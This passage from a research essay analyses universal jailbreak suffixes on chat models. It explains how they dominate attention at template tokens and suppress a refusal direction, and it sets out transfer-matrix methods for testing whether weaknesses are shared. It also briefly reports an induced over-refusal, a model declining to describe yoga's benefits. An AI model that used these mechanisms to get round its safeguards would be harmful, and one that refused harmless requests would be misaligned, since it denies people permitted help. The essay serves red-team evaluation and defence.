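The scores of all the tokens add up to 1. If the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1), the total is (4, 0), so the suffix scores 0.75 and the request 0.25. A score can exceed 1. If the contributions are (5, 0) and (−1, 0), the total is still (4, 0), but the suffix scores 1.25 and the request −0.25.

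On Gemma2, suffixes found by the gradient search were over 1.5 times as dominant as other text in the same position, including handwritten jailbreak instructions. In successful attacks, the request contributed very little.

### Cutting the connection and copying it

High dominance could be a side effect of a successful attack, so Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether it contributes to the success. In one experiment, a knockout, they stopped the template tokens from attending to the suffix in 1,000 successful attacks, and nearly all of the attacks failed. When they stopped later tokens from attending to the suffix instead, the attacks failed only occasionally.

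This result is less surprising than it looks because, with the connection cut, the suffix can't affect the first word of the response. The model therefore starts as it would have without the suffix, usually with a refusal. In a more informative version of the experiment, the researchers supplied a compliant opening, and the rest of the response could still draw on the suffix directly. Cutting the connection to the template tokens still stopped over 60% of the attacks for most suffixes, so the suffix's influence through these tokens extends beyond the opening words.

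However, attention weights add up to 1, so a template token that can't attend to the suffix attends more to everything else, including the harmful request. This may explain part of the effect.

The patching experiment worked in the opposite direction, using 300 pairs of attacks, each with one failed and one successful attack on the same request. When the researchers copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one, most of the failed attacks succeeded. Also copying the output at the first few response tokens raised the success rate only slightly. The copied vectors include information the template tokens took from the request, so the experiment locates the effect but doesn't isolate the suffix's contribution.

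The template tokens are the same for every request, so they are a plausible place for a shared weakness. Ben-Tov and colleagues also based a defence on weakening this connection.

### What a moderate correlation leaves open

If dominance makes suffixes widely effective, more dominant suffixes should have higher universality scores. Across 350 suffixes for Gemma2, the rank correlation between dominance and universality was 0.55 at layer 20, with a 95% interval of 0.47 to 0.62. There was no correlation in the first and last layers. On Qwen2.5, with 100 suffixes, the highest correlation was 0.62.

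The trend persisted when the researchers measured dominance on a single random request, and when they used only attacks that had ended in a refusal. The second result shows that high dominance is not just a sign that an attack has succeeded.

A correlation of 0.55 means that dominance accounts for about 30% of the variation in the suffixes' universality ranks. If the two sets of ranks are related as they would be for normally distributed quantities, the more dominant of two random suffixes is also the more universal about 69% of the time. The most universal suffixes consistently had very high dominance, so high dominance may be necessary but not sufficient for wide success.

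The correlation may also be misleading. Its interval is probably too narrow, because many of the suffixes came from intermediate steps of the same searches. Dominance also rises during a search, so if universality does too, the two will be correlated across steps even if neither causes the other. Comparing only finished suffixes would remove this problem.

Dominance measures how much a suffix contributes to the attention output, but two dominant suffixes could push the activation in different directions. Ben-Tov and colleagues found similar correlations when they measured each contribution along one fixed direction, the average difference between successful and failed attacks. Widely effective suffixes therefore seem to push the activation in roughly the same direction.

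### One direction for refusal

An earlier paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), found a direction in a model's activations that controls whether the model refuses. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues subtracted the model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones at several layers and template tokens, then kept the most effective difference. In 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, erasing this direction from the activations made the models answer many requests they normally refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

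The same study examined one suffix on one small model, using 128 harmful requests. The suffix reduced the activation's alignment with the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. With the suffix added, the attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction attended less to the request and more to the suffix, which fits the dominance results.

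Ball and colleagues tested this idea on their 10,000 suffixes for each of four models. They measured what they call a suffix's push, which is how far it moved the activation back along the refusal direction. With the other measures at their averages, a one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 in Llama 3.2 and by 21 to 37 in the other three models. Push was the strongest predictor in every model except Vicuna, where the request's own alignment with the refusal direction mattered more.

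They also measured how far each suffix moved the activation at right angles to the refusal direction. Together, the three measures explained 69% of the variation in success in Qwen2.5, 59% in Llama 2, 50% in Vicuna and 19% in Llama 3.2. Similarity between requests explained less than 5% in each model.

But the push may describe the outcome more than explain it. The refusal direction separates requests a model tends to refuse from those it tends to answer, so measuring it just before the response begins is close to measuring whether the model is about to refuse. Attacks that prevent refusal in quite different ways could therefore all show a large push.

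*Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction for harmfulness at the request tokens and a separate one for refusal at the template tokens. A model under attack may still represent a request as harmful but no longer refuse it. In those cases, the failure comes after the model detects the harm.

### Several directions, or a cone

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, dispute that refusal has only one direction. They used gradients to search for directions that control refusal, and found cones of them. A cone contains every direction made by mixing a few basic directions in positive proportions. All the models they tested had cones with up to five perpendicular basic directions.

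Perpendicular directions can still belong to one mechanism, because later layers may combine them. When the researchers removed one direction, the model's activations also became less aligned with a perpendicular one in later layers. Their stricter test for separate mechanisms therefore requires that removing either direction leave the activations' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer.

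Several directions passed, although each new one was less effective than the last. In one model, removing more of them at once suppressed refusal more often, as we would expect if they act separately. A suffix can also suppress one of these directions, so ordinary text input can affect it.

All the searches used the same target responses, which the researchers had generated using the single refusal direction. They acknowledge that this may have limited how distinct the mechanisms they found were. This is another version of the common-target problem, and it could make several mechanisms look more alike than they are.

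In a later study, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, requests for professional advice and questions too incomplete to answer. Most cosine similarities between these directions were 0.4 to 0.6. Safety refusals formed one cluster, and refusals due to missing information or abilities formed another.

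Cosines of this size are weak evidence of a common refusal mechanism, because ten of the 11 directions start from the same average of harmless prompts. If that average and the averages for two categories are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the cosine between the two directions is 0.5.

Removing the directions gives better evidence, because it measures behaviour. Joad and colleagues counted how many refusals of harmful prompts turned into answers:

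| Direction removed | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one category (range over 11) | 0–14% | 14–39% | 1–74% |
| From a mixture of all categories | 81% | 70% | 87% |

This pattern would be explained if each category's direction were the sum of a core shared by all categories and a part specific to that category. Suppose the core and the specific parts are equal in length and perpendicular to one another. Removing one category's direction then leaves half of the core, while removing the average of all 11 directions leaves only a twelfth. When Joad and colleagues broke the activations down into simpler features, they likewise found a small set shared by all categories and many features specific to a few.

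However, the paper's results are not entirely consistent. It reports that removing a safety direction made safety refusals collapse, but in the pooled test the main safety direction reversed only 2–14% of refusals.

The two accounts can both be true, because one well-chosen direction can be enough to switch refusal off even if several mechanisms contribute to it.

### What each account implies about gradients

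These accounts lead to different predictions about gradient agreement, but these are inferences, since none of the studies compared the gradients of individual requests at the template tokens.

Let z be the activation of the last template token at some layer, and suppose the attack's loss depends on z only through z's component along one refusal direction r. The gradient with respect to z is then a multiple of r for every request. If reducing that component always lowers the loss, any two of these gradients have a cosine similarity of 1.

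The gradient with respect to the suffix's embeddings is

gᵢ = cᵢ Jᵢᵀ r,

where cᵢ is a number and the matrix Jᵢ describes how changes to the suffix alter z on request i. The matrix depends on the request, so the token gradients may have little in common. With c₁ = c₂ = 1, Jᵢᵀr could be (1, 0) for one request and (−1, 0) for another. Their token gradients would then conflict completely, even though both attacks work by changing the same component.

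If different categories of request depend on different mechanisms, the gradients at z should form clusters. The table gives the cosines for idealized cases, using perpendicular directions and, in the last row, a core and category part of equal length:

| Account | Requests in one category | Requests in different categories |
|---|---|---|
| One refusal direction | 1 | 1 |
| A separate mechanism for each category | 1 | 0 |
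| A common core plus a category part | 1 | 0.5 |

Gradients could align even if several mechanisms were involved. If every request depended equally on two mechanisms, all the gradients would point along the sum of the two mechanisms' directions, and the cosines would again be 1. Real gradients would also follow this pattern less exactly, because the loss for a target response depends on its topic as well as on whether the model refuses.

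The clusters may also be broader than subject categories. Joad and colleagues found the clearest division between safety refusals and refusals for lack of information or ability. Ball and colleagues' harmful requests may all have belonged to a single cluster, which would help explain why similarity between requests hardly predicted whether a suffix would transfer from one to another.

### Similar weight gradients across unsafe prompts

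Weight gradients provide some evidence of agreement across prompts, but they mix two things. For a single token position and a weight matrix that turns an input a into an output, the weight gradient is the product of the output gradient h and a. The cosine between the weight gradients of two prompts is therefore

cos(h₁, h₂) · cos(a₁, a₂).

As with the linear classifier, this cosine is zero when the inputs are perpendicular, even if the output gradients are identical, so a low value is weak evidence against a shared mechanism.

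Xie and colleagues built a detector from Llama 2's weight gradients, but it was unclear whether unsafe prompts produced similar gradients because of their subject matter or because the model tends to refuse them. A further test points to refusal. The detector's average precision on XSTest was 0.936 with the safety-trained Llama 2 but 0.574 with the version without safety training, and random scores would give about 0.44. The prompts' subject matter was the same for both versions, so it can explain only a small part of the original result.

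Average precision also depended on the reply paired with each prompt. It was 0.914 with a refusing reply, almost as high as with a compliant one, but only 0.687 with a neutral word. The pattern is clearest when the reply commits the model to complying or refusing, which is further evidence that the pattern concerns refusal.

The pattern is much less reliable in longer conversations. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Llama 3.1, using 537 multi-turn attacks written by people. Scoring three user turns at a time, the detector ranked a random attack above a random harmless conversation 98% of the time when the harmless conversations were artificial, but only 76% of the time when they were drawn from 2,000 real ones. Chance would give 50%. Some of the real conversations contained jailbreak templates or other suspicious text,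 which probably lowered the 76% figure.

Adding context made detection worse. On the real conversations, scoring each turn separately gave 81%, while scoring all the user turns together gave 74%. Sheta and colleagues attribute the drop to dilution, in which harmless turns add gradients that pull the total away from the unsafe pattern.

The detector failed on automated attacks that begin with innocent questions and gradually narrow the topic. On 149 successful attacks, it performed at chance with single turns and scored only 31% with three, which means it usually rated the attacks as safer than ordinary conversations. Many successful attacks don't share the similarity in weight gradients, so it seems to be specific to openly harmful requests. This seriously limits its use for measuring weaknesses, because a model can fail on prompts that never produce the pattern.

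The pattern also did not carry over to another model. On Qwen2.5-7B, the detector reached at most 59%, even with a reference pattern computed for that model. Yet Ball and colleagues found that push along the refusal direction was a strong predictor in a smaller Qwen2.5 model. Weight gradients may therefore miss a shared mechanism that is visible in the activations, although the two studies used different prompts and model sizes.

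### Do different kinds of attack share a cause?

Most of the evidence for a shared cause comes from suffixes produced by one search method. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, looked for something common to many methods. They collected 10,800 attempts based on 300 harmful requests and 35 kinds of attack, including role-play and misspelled text. For each of five open models, they trained probes, small classifiers that read the model's activations at the end of the prompt, to predict whether an attack would succeed.

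When the test prompts came from the same kinds of attack as the training prompts, the probes were right at least 70% of the time, and over 80% in three of the models. Kirch and colleagues then trained probes with one of the ten most successful attacks left out each time. Average accuracy on the omitted attack was typically below 70%, and often worse than guessing. They conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt.

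A probe can have low accuracy on a new kind of attack even if that attack relies on the same features as the others. The new attack might raise the probe's score for every prompt, whether or not the attack succeeds. The probe may still rank the prompts correctly but predict success for all of them, because its threshold comes from other attacks. Measuring how well the probes rank the new prompts would separate this problem from a real difference in features. Kirch and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be a universal feature that their probes could not detect.

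The exception was a Mistral model without specific safety training, where probes carried over much better. This may be because attacks differ mainly in how they get around refusal, so they look more alike in a model that seldom refuses.

The attention study also suggests that different kinds of attack can succeed through different mechanisms. Handwritten jailbreak instructions were much less dominant at the template tokens than suffixes from the gradient search, so those that succeed probably depend less on displacing the request. A tester who finds aligned gradients using only suffixes therefore has evidence of a weakness shared across requests, but not across kinds of attack.

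## Testing whether a weakness is shared or local

Measurements inside a model leave it uncertain how many prompts fail for the same reason. A more direct test is to build an attack on some prompts and try it on others. This test works whether or not the attack uses gradients, so its results can also show whether gradient measurements are useful.

### The transfer matrix

The results go into a transfer matrix. Its entry Tᵢⱼ is the success rate on group j of an attack fitted to group i. In the simplest case each group is a single prompt. Suppose prompts 1 and 2 are about one topic and prompts 3 and 4 are about another. The table shows three idealized outcomes, with 1 for success and 0 for failure on prompts 1 to 4 in order:

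| Attack fitted to | Shared weakness | Group-level weaknesses | Local weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 |
| Prompt 3 | 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 0 |
| Prompt 4 | 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 0 1 |

If all four prompts share a weakness, every attack works on every prompt and the matrix is one uniform block. If the weaknesses are specific to a topic, the matrix has a separate block for each topic. If they are local to single prompts, each attack works only on its own prompt, so only the diagonal shows successful attacks.

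With larger groups, the tester builds each attack on some of a group's prompts and tests it on the rest, as well as on the other groups. If weaknesses are local to single prompts, success rates will be low everywhere, even on the diagonal, where attacks are tested on the remaining prompts from their own group. A weak search also produces low rates, so the tester needs to know how well each attack works on the prompts used to build it. If it works only on those prompts, the weakness looks local. If it fails even on those, the tester can't use its row to judge whether the weakness is shared.

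The off-diagonal entries also help to distinguish one flaw from a combination of tricks. An attack optimized only on group A was not selected for tricks that work on group B, so its success on B suggests that the groups have a flaw in common. A row for an attack fitted to all the groups together is also useful. If this attack works on every group but each single-group attack works only on its own, the combined attack probably contains several tricks. The prompts then share a weakness, since one attack defeats them all, but their failures have different causes.

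Testers must choose how high the rates have to be for a weakness to count as shared. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) notes that there is no natural cutoff for calling a perturbation universal. Testers should therefore fix their cutoff before running the attacks and publish the whole matrix.

### Easy prompts and strong attacks

Real matrices are less tidy. The bands that Ball and colleagues found, which come from easy prompts and strong suffixes, can look like blocks, as in this invented example:

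| Attack fitted to | Success on group A | Success on group B |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70% | 40% |
| Group B | 50% | 20% |

The first row alone suggests that the attack exploits something specific to group A. But the attack fitted to group B also does 30 points better on A, so group A is simply easier. The useful quantity is the interaction,

(T_AA − T_AB) − (T_BA − T_BB),

which is zero here. If the second attack had succeeded on 50% of group B, the interaction would be 30 points, and the matrix would be evidence of group-level weaknesses. With more groups, the tester can predict each entry from its row and column averages and look for blocks in the differences. Ball and colleagues modelled the odds of success rather than the rate, which works better when many rates are close to 0 or 100%.

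The same adjustment changes how one published matrix looks. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, took 15 suffixes built on requests from five categories and tried them on 29 other requests to Mistral-7B, an open language model. These are the success rates for the three largest target categories:

| Suffixes built on | Chemical or biological | Cybercrime | Illegal activity |
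|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological | 48% | 38% | 54% |
| Cybercrime | 33% | 48% | 79% |
| Illegal activity | 43% | 39% | 78% |
| Other harmful requests | 33% | 38% | 71% |
| Misinformation | 21% | 29% | 56% |

Wertheizer and colleagues conclude that the suffixes carry a general signal to comply, not one tied to a category, because cybercrime suffixes succeeded 48% of the time on cybercrime, 79% on illegal activity and 100% on misinformation. But every set of suffixes did worst on cybercrime and best on misinformation among these three categories, so comparing one set's success rates across categories mixes the effect of the suffix with the difficulty of the requests. The reported percentages also imply that misinformation was tested with a single request, so the 100% comes from three attempts.

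Comparing suffixes within a column keeps the requests fixed. Chemical and biological suffixes did best on chemical and biological requests, as did cybercrime suffixes on cybercrime, and illegal-activity suffixes came within about a point of the best on illegal activity. Across all five categories, suffixes succeeded on 61% of attempts in their own category, compared with the 54% predicted from the row and column averages. This difference is a hint of group-level weaknesses on top of a much larger shared one, but with so few suffixes it could easily be chance.

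The same suffixes succeeded less than 1% of the time on Llama-3 and Vicuna and 5.3% of the time on a larger Qwen model. With so few successes, the matrix is nearly all zeros and has no visible blocks, whatever weaknesses the model has.

### Averages and worst groups

A single average can hide the difference between a shared weakness and a group-level one. Suppose a tester tries two attacks on four groups of 50 held-out prompts:

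| Successes out of 50 | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50% |
| Attack 2 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |

An attack's worst-group rate is its success rate in the group where it succeeds least often. Attack 1 exploits a weakness present in every group, while Attack 2 exploits one that groups A and B have and C and D apparently lack. The averages alone would make the two attacks look equally universal.

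The worst-group rate has its own bias, because the lowest of several noisy measurements tends to be too low. If an attack's true rate is 50% in all four groups, the lowest measured rate will be about 43% on average. Retesting the worst group on new prompts removes the bias.

An observed success rate of zero also doesn't prove that an attack never works. If an attack's true success rate is p, the chance of no successes in 50 independent attempts is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is 5.8%, so zero successes in 50 attempts still allows a true rate of about 6%. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that lowering this limit to 1% takes 299 attempts without a success.

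Similar prompts make the limit weaker still. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of prompts written from each template and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the 50 prompts come from five templates and ρ is 0.1, they are worth about 26 independent prompts, and zero successes allows a true rate of about 11%. Kaur treats this substitution as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

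An assessment of how exposed a model is should also consider the group where attacks work best. Breaking the model that Davies describes took hours for biological misuse and minutes for other harmful requests, so an average over both would be misleading. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, reports results for each type of hazard as well as overall. It measures how much the share of acceptable responses drops when testers apply publicly known attacks.

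### The same requests in several contexts

Groups of prompts usually differ in more than one way. If the fraud requests in a test set are long emails and the chemistry requests are short questions, a block in the matrix could come from either the topic or the format.

A crossed design separates the two by putting every request into every context. A tester might write each of 50 requests as a short question, as an email and as part of a longer document, giving 150 prompts. Because every context contains the same requests, differences in their difficulty cancel out. The design also meets Zhang and Cheng's condition that gradients be compared on shared inputs.

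Crossing also makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose an attack succeeds on 30 of 50 requests written as short questions and 20 of 50 written as emails. If the two formats used different requests, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 20. If they used the same requests, and all 20 that succeeded as emails also succeeded as questions, then ten requests changed result between formats, all in the same direction. That would happen by chance only about one time in 500.

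The tester has to hold out whole requests, in every format. If the tester builds the attack using a request written as an email, then tests it on the same request written as a short question, the attack may succeed because it was fitted to that request, and the result would look like transfer between formats.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) shows that it is practical to apply every attack strategy to every request at scale. The study combined 33 strategies with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten responses to each prompt from 20 open models. It examined transfer between models and found that attack strength on one model better predicted success on another when the models were more similar. A tester could use the same layout to compare strategies or topics within one model.

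### Controls

All the attacks in a matrix need to be optimized with the same amount of computation and on the same number of prompts. Otherwise one group may seem to have a more general weakness only because its attack was optimized for longer.

The entries in the matrix also need to be based on the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a prompt with a 1% chance of failing on each attempt will fail at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time. They sampled 50 responses from Llama 2 to each of 160 unmodified requests, and for 83% of the requests at least one response counted as a success. A matrix that records the best of many attempts can therefore show uniform success even when no attack was used.

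Two extra rows measure this background success rate, one for prompts with no attack and one for random suffixes of the same length. If random text succeeds 15% of the time, an entry of 15% is not evidence of transfer. Ball and colleagues left out of their charts the prompts that the model answered without a suffix.

Judging errors can also create blocks. If an attack never works on group C but the judge wrongly counts 10% of the responses as harmful, the matrix will show a 10% success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems. A tester should therefore check a sample of the judge's decisions in every group.

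Search results vary with the random seed, so each row needs several searches with different seeds. Kaur argues that a red-teaming campaign in which each step depends on the last counts as one trial, however many prompts it involves. By the same reasoning, a search on group A whose attack fails on group B counts as one failure, even if the tester tried the attack on 50 prompts. If the attacks from five independent searches all fail to transfer, up to 45% of such searches might still produce an attack that transfers. A tester who picks the best seed has to measure its success rate on fresh prompts.

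Kaur also recommends a positive control, which here would be a model already known to have a shared weakness. Suppose the search appears to find a shared attack in 90% of runs on such a model and in 10% of runs on a model without a shared weakness. One failed run on a new model then divides the odds that it has a shared weakness by nine. If false positives raise the second figure to 85%, a failed run divides the odds by only 1.5.

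### Do gradient clusters predict the blocks?

Building a transfer matrix takes many searches, but a tester can compute one gradient per prompt before any search begins. If gradients reflect the model's weaknesses, clusters of prompts whose early gradients agree should match the blocks that later appear in the matrix.

No published study appears to have tested this. A test could go as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for each of 40 prompts at the start of the search and at a few early points on a common path.
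2. Group the prompts by the cosines between their gradients, and fix the groups before building any attacks.
3. Build attacks on single prompts, with five seeds each, and try each of the 200 attacks on the other 39 prompts. This takes 7,800 responses.
4. Remove the row and column effects, and compare transfer within clusters with transfer between them.
5. Shuffle the cluster labels among the prompts many times to find out how large a difference chance would produce.

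Single-prompt attacks suit this test because they do not depend on an aggregation rule. They also let the tester shuffle the labels without building new attacks.

The test has to measure whether finished attacks succeed. Early changes in the loss would confirm the prediction automatically, because a small step along one prompt's gradient raises the loss on every prompt whose gradient agrees with it. The results of finished attacks could contradict the prediction, as in the earlier examples with a curved boundary and with token replacements.

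The clusters should predict transfer better than both chance and groups based on topic, length or format, since prompts with similar gradients may also share those features. Those groups take almost no effort to find, so if they predict transfer equally well, the gradients have added no useful information. The tester should also compare the cosines with a chance baseline and repeat the test with varied target outputs.

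Even good gradient measurements could predict only part of the transfer matrix, because the cosine between two prompts' gradients is symmetric and transfer may not be. An attack fitted to a difficult prompt may work on an easy one even when an attack fitted to the easy prompt fails on the difficult one. Subtracting row and column effects removes much of this asymmetry, and averaging Tᵢⱼ and Tⱼᵢ removes the rest.

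There may also be few blocks to predict, since bands explained most of the variation in Ball and colleagues' data. To check for other structure, a tester could build one matrix from half the seeds and another from the rest, then adjust both for the bands. If the adjusted matrices don't resemble each other, gradients have no stable structure to predict. Ball and colleagues' data include enough seeds per request for this check, and researchers would need to add only the gradients to run the whole test.

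The closest existing result comes from training rather than attacks. Zhang and Cheng clustered toxicity tests by their weight gradients and compared the clusters with known biological pathways. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.65 with nine groups and 0.18 with two. The 0.65 is less impressive than it looks because sorting 12 tests into nine groups leaves at most six pairs that can share a group, so the score depends on a few close pairs, such as two tests of the same receptor. The method did poorly at finding broad groups, which are the ones a red-teamer would most like to find.

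By the 20th pass through the data, the pattern of cosines already had a correlation of 0.73 with the final pattern. If attacks showed a similar result, a tester could stop measuring early.

### Maps of failures across models

A transfer matrix describes one model. To find out whether different models fail on the same kinds of prompt, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (*Manifold of Failure*, 2026) mapped prompts onto a grid of 625 cells by how indirectly each prompt makes its request and how much authority it claims. An automated search then looked for the prompt in each cell that produced the most harmful response.

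For five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Large 3, they counted how many of the models the search had exploited in each cell:

| Models exploited | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 64 | 43 | 28 | 30 | 28 |

The search exploited no model in another 296 cells. That brings the count to 489, leaving 136 cells that the published figures do not cover.

The search exploited all five models in the same 28 cells, far more than coincidence would produce. On average, it exploited each model in about 99 cells. If these were scattered independently over the whole grid, we would expect less than one cell in common. Even if they were confined to the 193 cells where at least one model failed, we would expect about seven.

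But the search may also have caused some of the overlap. For each model, it filled less than 30% of the grid on average, and it always used the same methods for changing prompts, so it may have explored the same regions each time. The 296 cells without a failure may be mostly unexplored rather than safe. Munshi and colleagues also report overlaps of 0.48 to 0.69 between pairs of models, where 1 would mean identical sets of cells. However, these sets include every cell the search filled, whether or not the response was harmful.

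Finding the same vulnerable cell in several models is also weaker evidence of a shared weakness than finding one prompt that works on all of them. The search could use a different prompt for each model, so the map shows only that certain styles of request are risky for several models.

The map also depends on the cutoff for failure. Munshi and colleagues counted a cell as a failure if its harm score was above 0.5. In a separate experiment with a larger search, GPT-5-Mini had no failures by this standard, but its average score was 0.47 and its highest was 0.50. With a slightly lower cutoff, many cells could have counted as failures.

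Attack success rates can also be related across topics even when the topics have no attack in common. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compared models by their responses in 12 categories, one of them harmless. On average, similarity in the adult-content category best predicted how often attacks would succeed on a model in the other categories. A tester could use this to decide which models to examine first. However, a poorly defended model may be vulnerable to different attacks in each category, so the result does not show that the categories share a weakness.

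### Coverage and success rate

An automated attacker that chooses its own prompts can reach a high success rate by repeatedly exploiting the same weakness. Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *RedTopic* that existing methods with higher success rates covered a narrower range of topics. One attacker wrote mostly about hackers and another mostly about assassins. Standard measures of variety did not detect the narrow range of topics because the wording kept changing.

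Ding and colleagues measure topic diversity by how much each prompt and its response differ from their nearest neighbours in a safety classifier's internal representations. In their illustration, the two narrow attackers scored 0.02 and 0.01, and their method scored 0.14. But they trained their method to raise this score, so a measure it had not been trained on would be a fairer test.

An attacker's success rate is not an estimate of how widespread a weakness is, because the attacker chose where to look. In the maps of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the search used by Munshi and colleagues filled 227 cells and found failures in 64% of them. Another search with the same number of queries filled 395 cells and found failures in 18%. Both searches tested the same model, so each percentage depends on the search as well as the model. To estimate how common failures are, a tester needs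 a fixed set of prompts, as in the transfer matrix. The attackers are more useful for suggesting which groups that set should include.

### Universality in official evaluations

Official testers in 2026 consider universality important, but they usually report the effort needed to find a universal attack instead of its success rate in each group. According to Computer Weekly, the UK AI Security Institute's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak for earlier models and several hours for later ones. The institute also reports a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, but only for certain categories of request.

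FAR.AI, an independent research organization, measures the effort in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) ranked four models by the estimated cost of reliably getting their help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by a factor of more than 100. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Like zero successes in 50, this result sets a limit but does not show that no such attack exists.

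Anthropic's 2026 draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks has four factors: breadth, how much capability an attacker gains, how easily the attacker can put the jailbreak to use, and how easy it is to discover. On this scale, a local weakness can be more serious than a shared one. A technique that works on only one software vulnerability scores zero for breadth, but it can still receive a high overall rating if, for example, it reveals a critical flaw in widely used software.

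## What happens when a shared weakness is repaired

A transfer matrix shows which prompts the same attack works on, but it may work on them for different reasons. Repairing the model provides further evidence about whether the cause is shared. If one flaw explains the attack's success on many prompts, a developer who removes the flaw using some of those prompts should protect the others too, and a new search on the repaired model should find no shared attack of similar strength.

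The new search matters because an attack fitted closely to a model's weights may stop working after almost any change to them. If an old attack fails when retested, the flaw may have been repaired, or it may still be exploitable with a different attack.

### Patching ten perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2016) tried the simplest repair, which is to keep training the network on perturbed images. They used VGG-F, an ImageNet classifier, which a single universal perturbation fooled on 93.7% of held-out images. They computed ten universal perturbations and trained the network for five more passes through the data, adding one of the ten at random to about half of the images. For each image they scaled the perturbation to the smallest size that fooled the network, which they found less prone to overfitting than a fixed size.

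They then built a new perturbation for the retrained network, which fooled it on 76.2% of held-out images. After a second round of retraining, with ten new perturbations, the fooling rate was 80.0%, and no later round brought it below 76.2%. Each figure comes from a newly built perturbation, so the small rise may reflect variation between searches.

The first round helped so little because universal perturbations are diverse. Suppose the vulnerable directions fill a 100-dimensional subspace, and retraining makes the network immune along ten of those dimensions. A random vector from the subspace still has about 95% of its length in the other 90, so a new perturbation can be almost as strong as the old ones.

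On this account, though, ten rounds should have covered the whole subspace. The network may have lost its protection against the first ten perturbations while it trained on the next ten, or retraining may have created new vulnerable directions. Retesting the first ten perturbations after the second round would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, the failed repair is not evidence that the weakness was local, since a single perturbation had fooled the network on nearly all the held-out images.

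### Training against a perturbation that keeps changing

Universal adversarial training, the method of Shafahi and colleagues, replaces the fixed pool with one perturbation that changes along with the network. If θ stands for the network's weights, the problem is to

choose θ to minimize the maximum over d of the average of loss(xᵢ, d; θ), with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

The inner maximization is the search for a shared attack, and the outer minimization is the repair. Solving the inner problem from scratch after every change to the weights would be very slow, so the method alternates between them:

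1. Add the current perturbation d to every image in a batch.
2. Move the weights one step against their gradient, which lowers the average loss.
3. Average the images' gradients with respect to d, and move each pixel of d in the direction of the average's sign, which raises the loss.
4. Bring d back within the size limit and keep it for the next batch.

Step 3 takes the unweighted mean of the gradients, so the network mostly learns to resist perturbations that can be found by following that mean. Inputs whose gradients conflict with the majority's may get less protection.

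The researchers attacked the finished networks with newly built universal perturbations. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 at size 8:

| Training method | No attack | New universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Fitted attacks, one step each | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Fitted attacks, seven steps each | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| Universal, Adam steps | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| Universal, sign steps | 93.5% | 91.8% |

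After universal training, a new shared perturbation lowered the network's accuracy by less than three percentage points, compared with 86 points after ordinary training. Universal training roughly doubles the training time, and training on seven-step fitted attacks takes about four times as much computation as universal training. A faster version computes both gradients in one pass and adds almost no time, but the network it produced was 86.1% accurate under attack.

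The results on ImageNet were more mixed. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, universal training raised accuracy under a new universal perturbation from 3.9% to 42.0% but lowered accuracy on unmodified images from 56.4% to 49.5%. The version that needs less computation reached only 28.3% under attack. ResNet-101, a larger network, reached 74.4% under attack, compared with 7.2% after ordinary training.

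These numbers also depend on the strength of the new search. Liu and colleagues (2023) more than doubled the fooling rate on one network by changing how the search combined gradients, so a better way of combining them might find shared perturbations that averaging missed here.

Attacks fitted to single images still reduced accuracy to 17.2% for the network trained with sign steps and to 2.6% for the one trained with Adam steps. The second network therefore classified at least 89% of the test images correctly under the best shared perturbation found but misclassified them under a fitted attack of the same size. By the definitions used here, the repair removed most of the shared weakness and left local weaknesses almost everywhere. The two networks were almost equally resistant to shared attacks but differed greatly in their resistance to fitted ones, so testing one kind of resistance is a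 poor substitute for testing the other.

### Repairing a suspected cause

A developer with a theory about the flaw can target its cause instead of particular perturbations. Sun and colleagues measured the entropy of each layer's activations, which is high when many neurons contribute and low when a few dominate. Adding a universal perturbation to an image lowered the entropy, especially in deep layers, where it approached the entropy of the perturbation alone. They concluded that a few strong features from the perturbation were overriding the image's features.

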